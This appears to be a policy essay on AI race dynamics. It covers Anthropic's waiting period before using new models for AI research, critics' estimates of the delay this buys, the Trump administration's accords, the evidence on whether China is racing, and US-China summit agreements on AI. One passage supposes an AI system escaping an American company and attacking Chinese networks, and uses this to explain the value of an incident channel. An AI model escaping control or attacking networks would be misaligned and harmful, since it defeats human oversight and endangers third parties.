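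Under the self-improvement limit, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before. They rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer delay.

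Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Embedded evaluators have also started work at Anthropic, after it agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR.

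Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
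| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures hold only if a company observes the wait throughout the takeoff, which is a generous assumption. A wait only partly slows research, because the company can still use its previous model. Postponing pretraining by six weeks does even less, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. His group has elsewhere proposed automating AI research only with models at least nine months old, a wait about twenty times as long as Anthropic's.

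Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the September essay's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop. If AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, which he considers optimistic, six waits would add at most 84 days.

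Anthropic's measures still have some value as a precedent because they show that a leading company can bind itself to a waiting period, and Lifland welcomes the practice this gives. But he would prefer the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would want the United States to resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then to go as slowly as it could without losing.

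Anthropic's Dario Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will draw others into a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run the race to the top, and so encourages competitors to join both races. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can also set a good example from behind, though less powerfully.

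### Washington's answer

Donald Trump responded to the September debate with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this alongside his promise to stay ahead of China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and note that his administration cites the risk of losing ground when it argues against regulation. Amodei, arguing for a slowdown, wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the United States and the world, a warning also used to argue for speeding up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes Trump's side and praises his instincts.

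On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on what he calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of those measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive and said the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. According to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026), the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding. That would matter a good deal because a company that skips a voluntary audit to save time faces no penalty.

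Opponents of the race have also sued to stop it. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity, Claims Journal reports. If they won, an order would bind five major competitors at once, which none of those companies can achieve by pausing alone, but it would not bind developers in China.

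### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China certainly competes in AI, but Rendall and colleagues think the public evidence suggests that its government is not trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate its rivals. They do not see the secrecy and tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not obviously talk or act as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also wrote the earlier case against racing, so this assessment is not independent of it.

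China's official plans give some support to those who doubt it is racing to build superintelligence. Its 2017 plan aims for world leadership in AI by 2030, but that need not mean superintelligence. The "AI Plus" plan that its cabinet issued in August 2025 is mostly about getting people to use AI. It targets 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and sets no target for superintelligence. Chinese companies also publish the weights of some of their best models, which the government would have reason to stop if it expected a short lead to decide everything.

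There is evidence on the other side. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that AGI now looked certain and was only a first step toward superintelligence that could keep improving itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI. These are companies' goals and not the state's, but the American race also began with companies, and China's government has not stopped the Chinese ones. Chinese developers have also stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips.

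That shortage of chips makes China's conduct hard to interpret. A government that didn't believe in superintelligence would put its limited computing power into everyday uses of AI, but so might one that badly wanted superintelligence and didn't yet have the chips for the largest training runs. Publishing weights is also ambiguous, since a follower has no lead to protect and can win users and outside developers this way. And a secret state project would not appear in public plans. The evidence suggests that China has not openly committed itself to this race, but it doesn't show what China would do with more chips.

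The United States has been inconsistent about restricting China's access to chips. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened its export controls, at one stage allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that a small lead would decide the future would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it catch up. By November the United States had changed direction, tightening its chip restrictions just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

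Aschenbrenner argued that a lead would give the leader time to work on safety, and assumed that the leader would want to use it that way. Rendall and colleagues also cite American conduct against this argument. They observe that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of global AI dominance but shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. If they are right, a longer lead might only let the United States reach the danger earlier.

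### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. The first was Xi's state visit to Washington in September, which the White House recorded in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two governments agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Chinese state media confirmed this. It also reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, and that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

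The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Despite its name, then, the dialogue could deal only with existing chatbots.

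They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the meeting, reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reports Trump's remark that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but without going into a specific definition.

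| Meeting | Item | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September | Channel for AI incidents | Agreed; both sides confirm it |
| September | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November | Announced by the White House |
| November | Action plan for "strategic stability" | Agreed, according to Xinhua |
| November | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Agreed, according to BigGo Finance |
| November | Interest in superintelligence | Trump's description of the talks |

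An incident channel is useful even between states that continue to race. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a quick message might stop China from mistaking the attack for a deliberate one. But the channel relies on each side to report its own accidents, while a halt would need inspectors who could find what a government tried to hide.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disagreements about AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new American curbs to test the improved relationship. The curbs make sense if the aim is to lengthen America's lead, and Amodei wants to combine them with talks, but China may see them as evidence that the United States is trying to win. The two leaders had planned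 to meet again in the United States before the end of the year.

### How belief in a race can create one

Rendall and colleagues warn that China might feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. The earlier version of the coordination game shows how this could happen. Each side does best to hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose the United States and China are each 60% confident, so both hold back. American officials then hear a false report that China is racing. Their confidence falls to 40%, so they speed up. China sees the new data centres, loses confidence too, and speeds up. American officials can now cite China's behaviour as proof of the original report.

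In a prisoner's dilemma, talk of a race would not make either side more likely to race, because both would race whatever they believed. People who worry about the rhetoric are therefore assuming that mutual restraint is possible. Denials do little to reassure the other side, since a government that was racing would also deny it. To be believed, China would have to show something that a racing state would be reluctant to reveal, such as how it uses its largest data centres.

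The story has also shaped policy directly. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo describes how many American policymakers and think tanks came to see the competition as zero-sum, won by whoever first reaches something like AGI. In 2024, for example, a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Similar ideas partly motivated export controls, which give China a reason to build its own chip industry whether or not it wants superintelligence.

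Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues compare them with earlier groups that had inside information, stood to gain from confrontation, and exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies know more about frontier models than the officials who would regulate them, so those officials may struggle to check the companies' claims. A company that persuades the government it is racing China can ask for lighter regulation, public money and restrictions on foreign competitors. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", both of which would help Meta.

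Anthropic uses the argument too, though it also supports regulation. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI and that America's main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. It credits export controls with protecting the American lead in computing power. Those controls also handicap Chinese competitors that Anthropic accuses of copying its models.

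A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false. Companies' interests differ, since Nvidia earns money by selling chips and has argued for selling more of them to China. A company's actions are better evidence of what it believes when they require a sacrifice. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of pretraining, which is some evidence that it believes its own warnings about safety. In September 2025 it also barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, and Amodei said the following February that this meant forgoing several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic probably believes its warnings about both safety and China, but governments still have to check them against other evidence.
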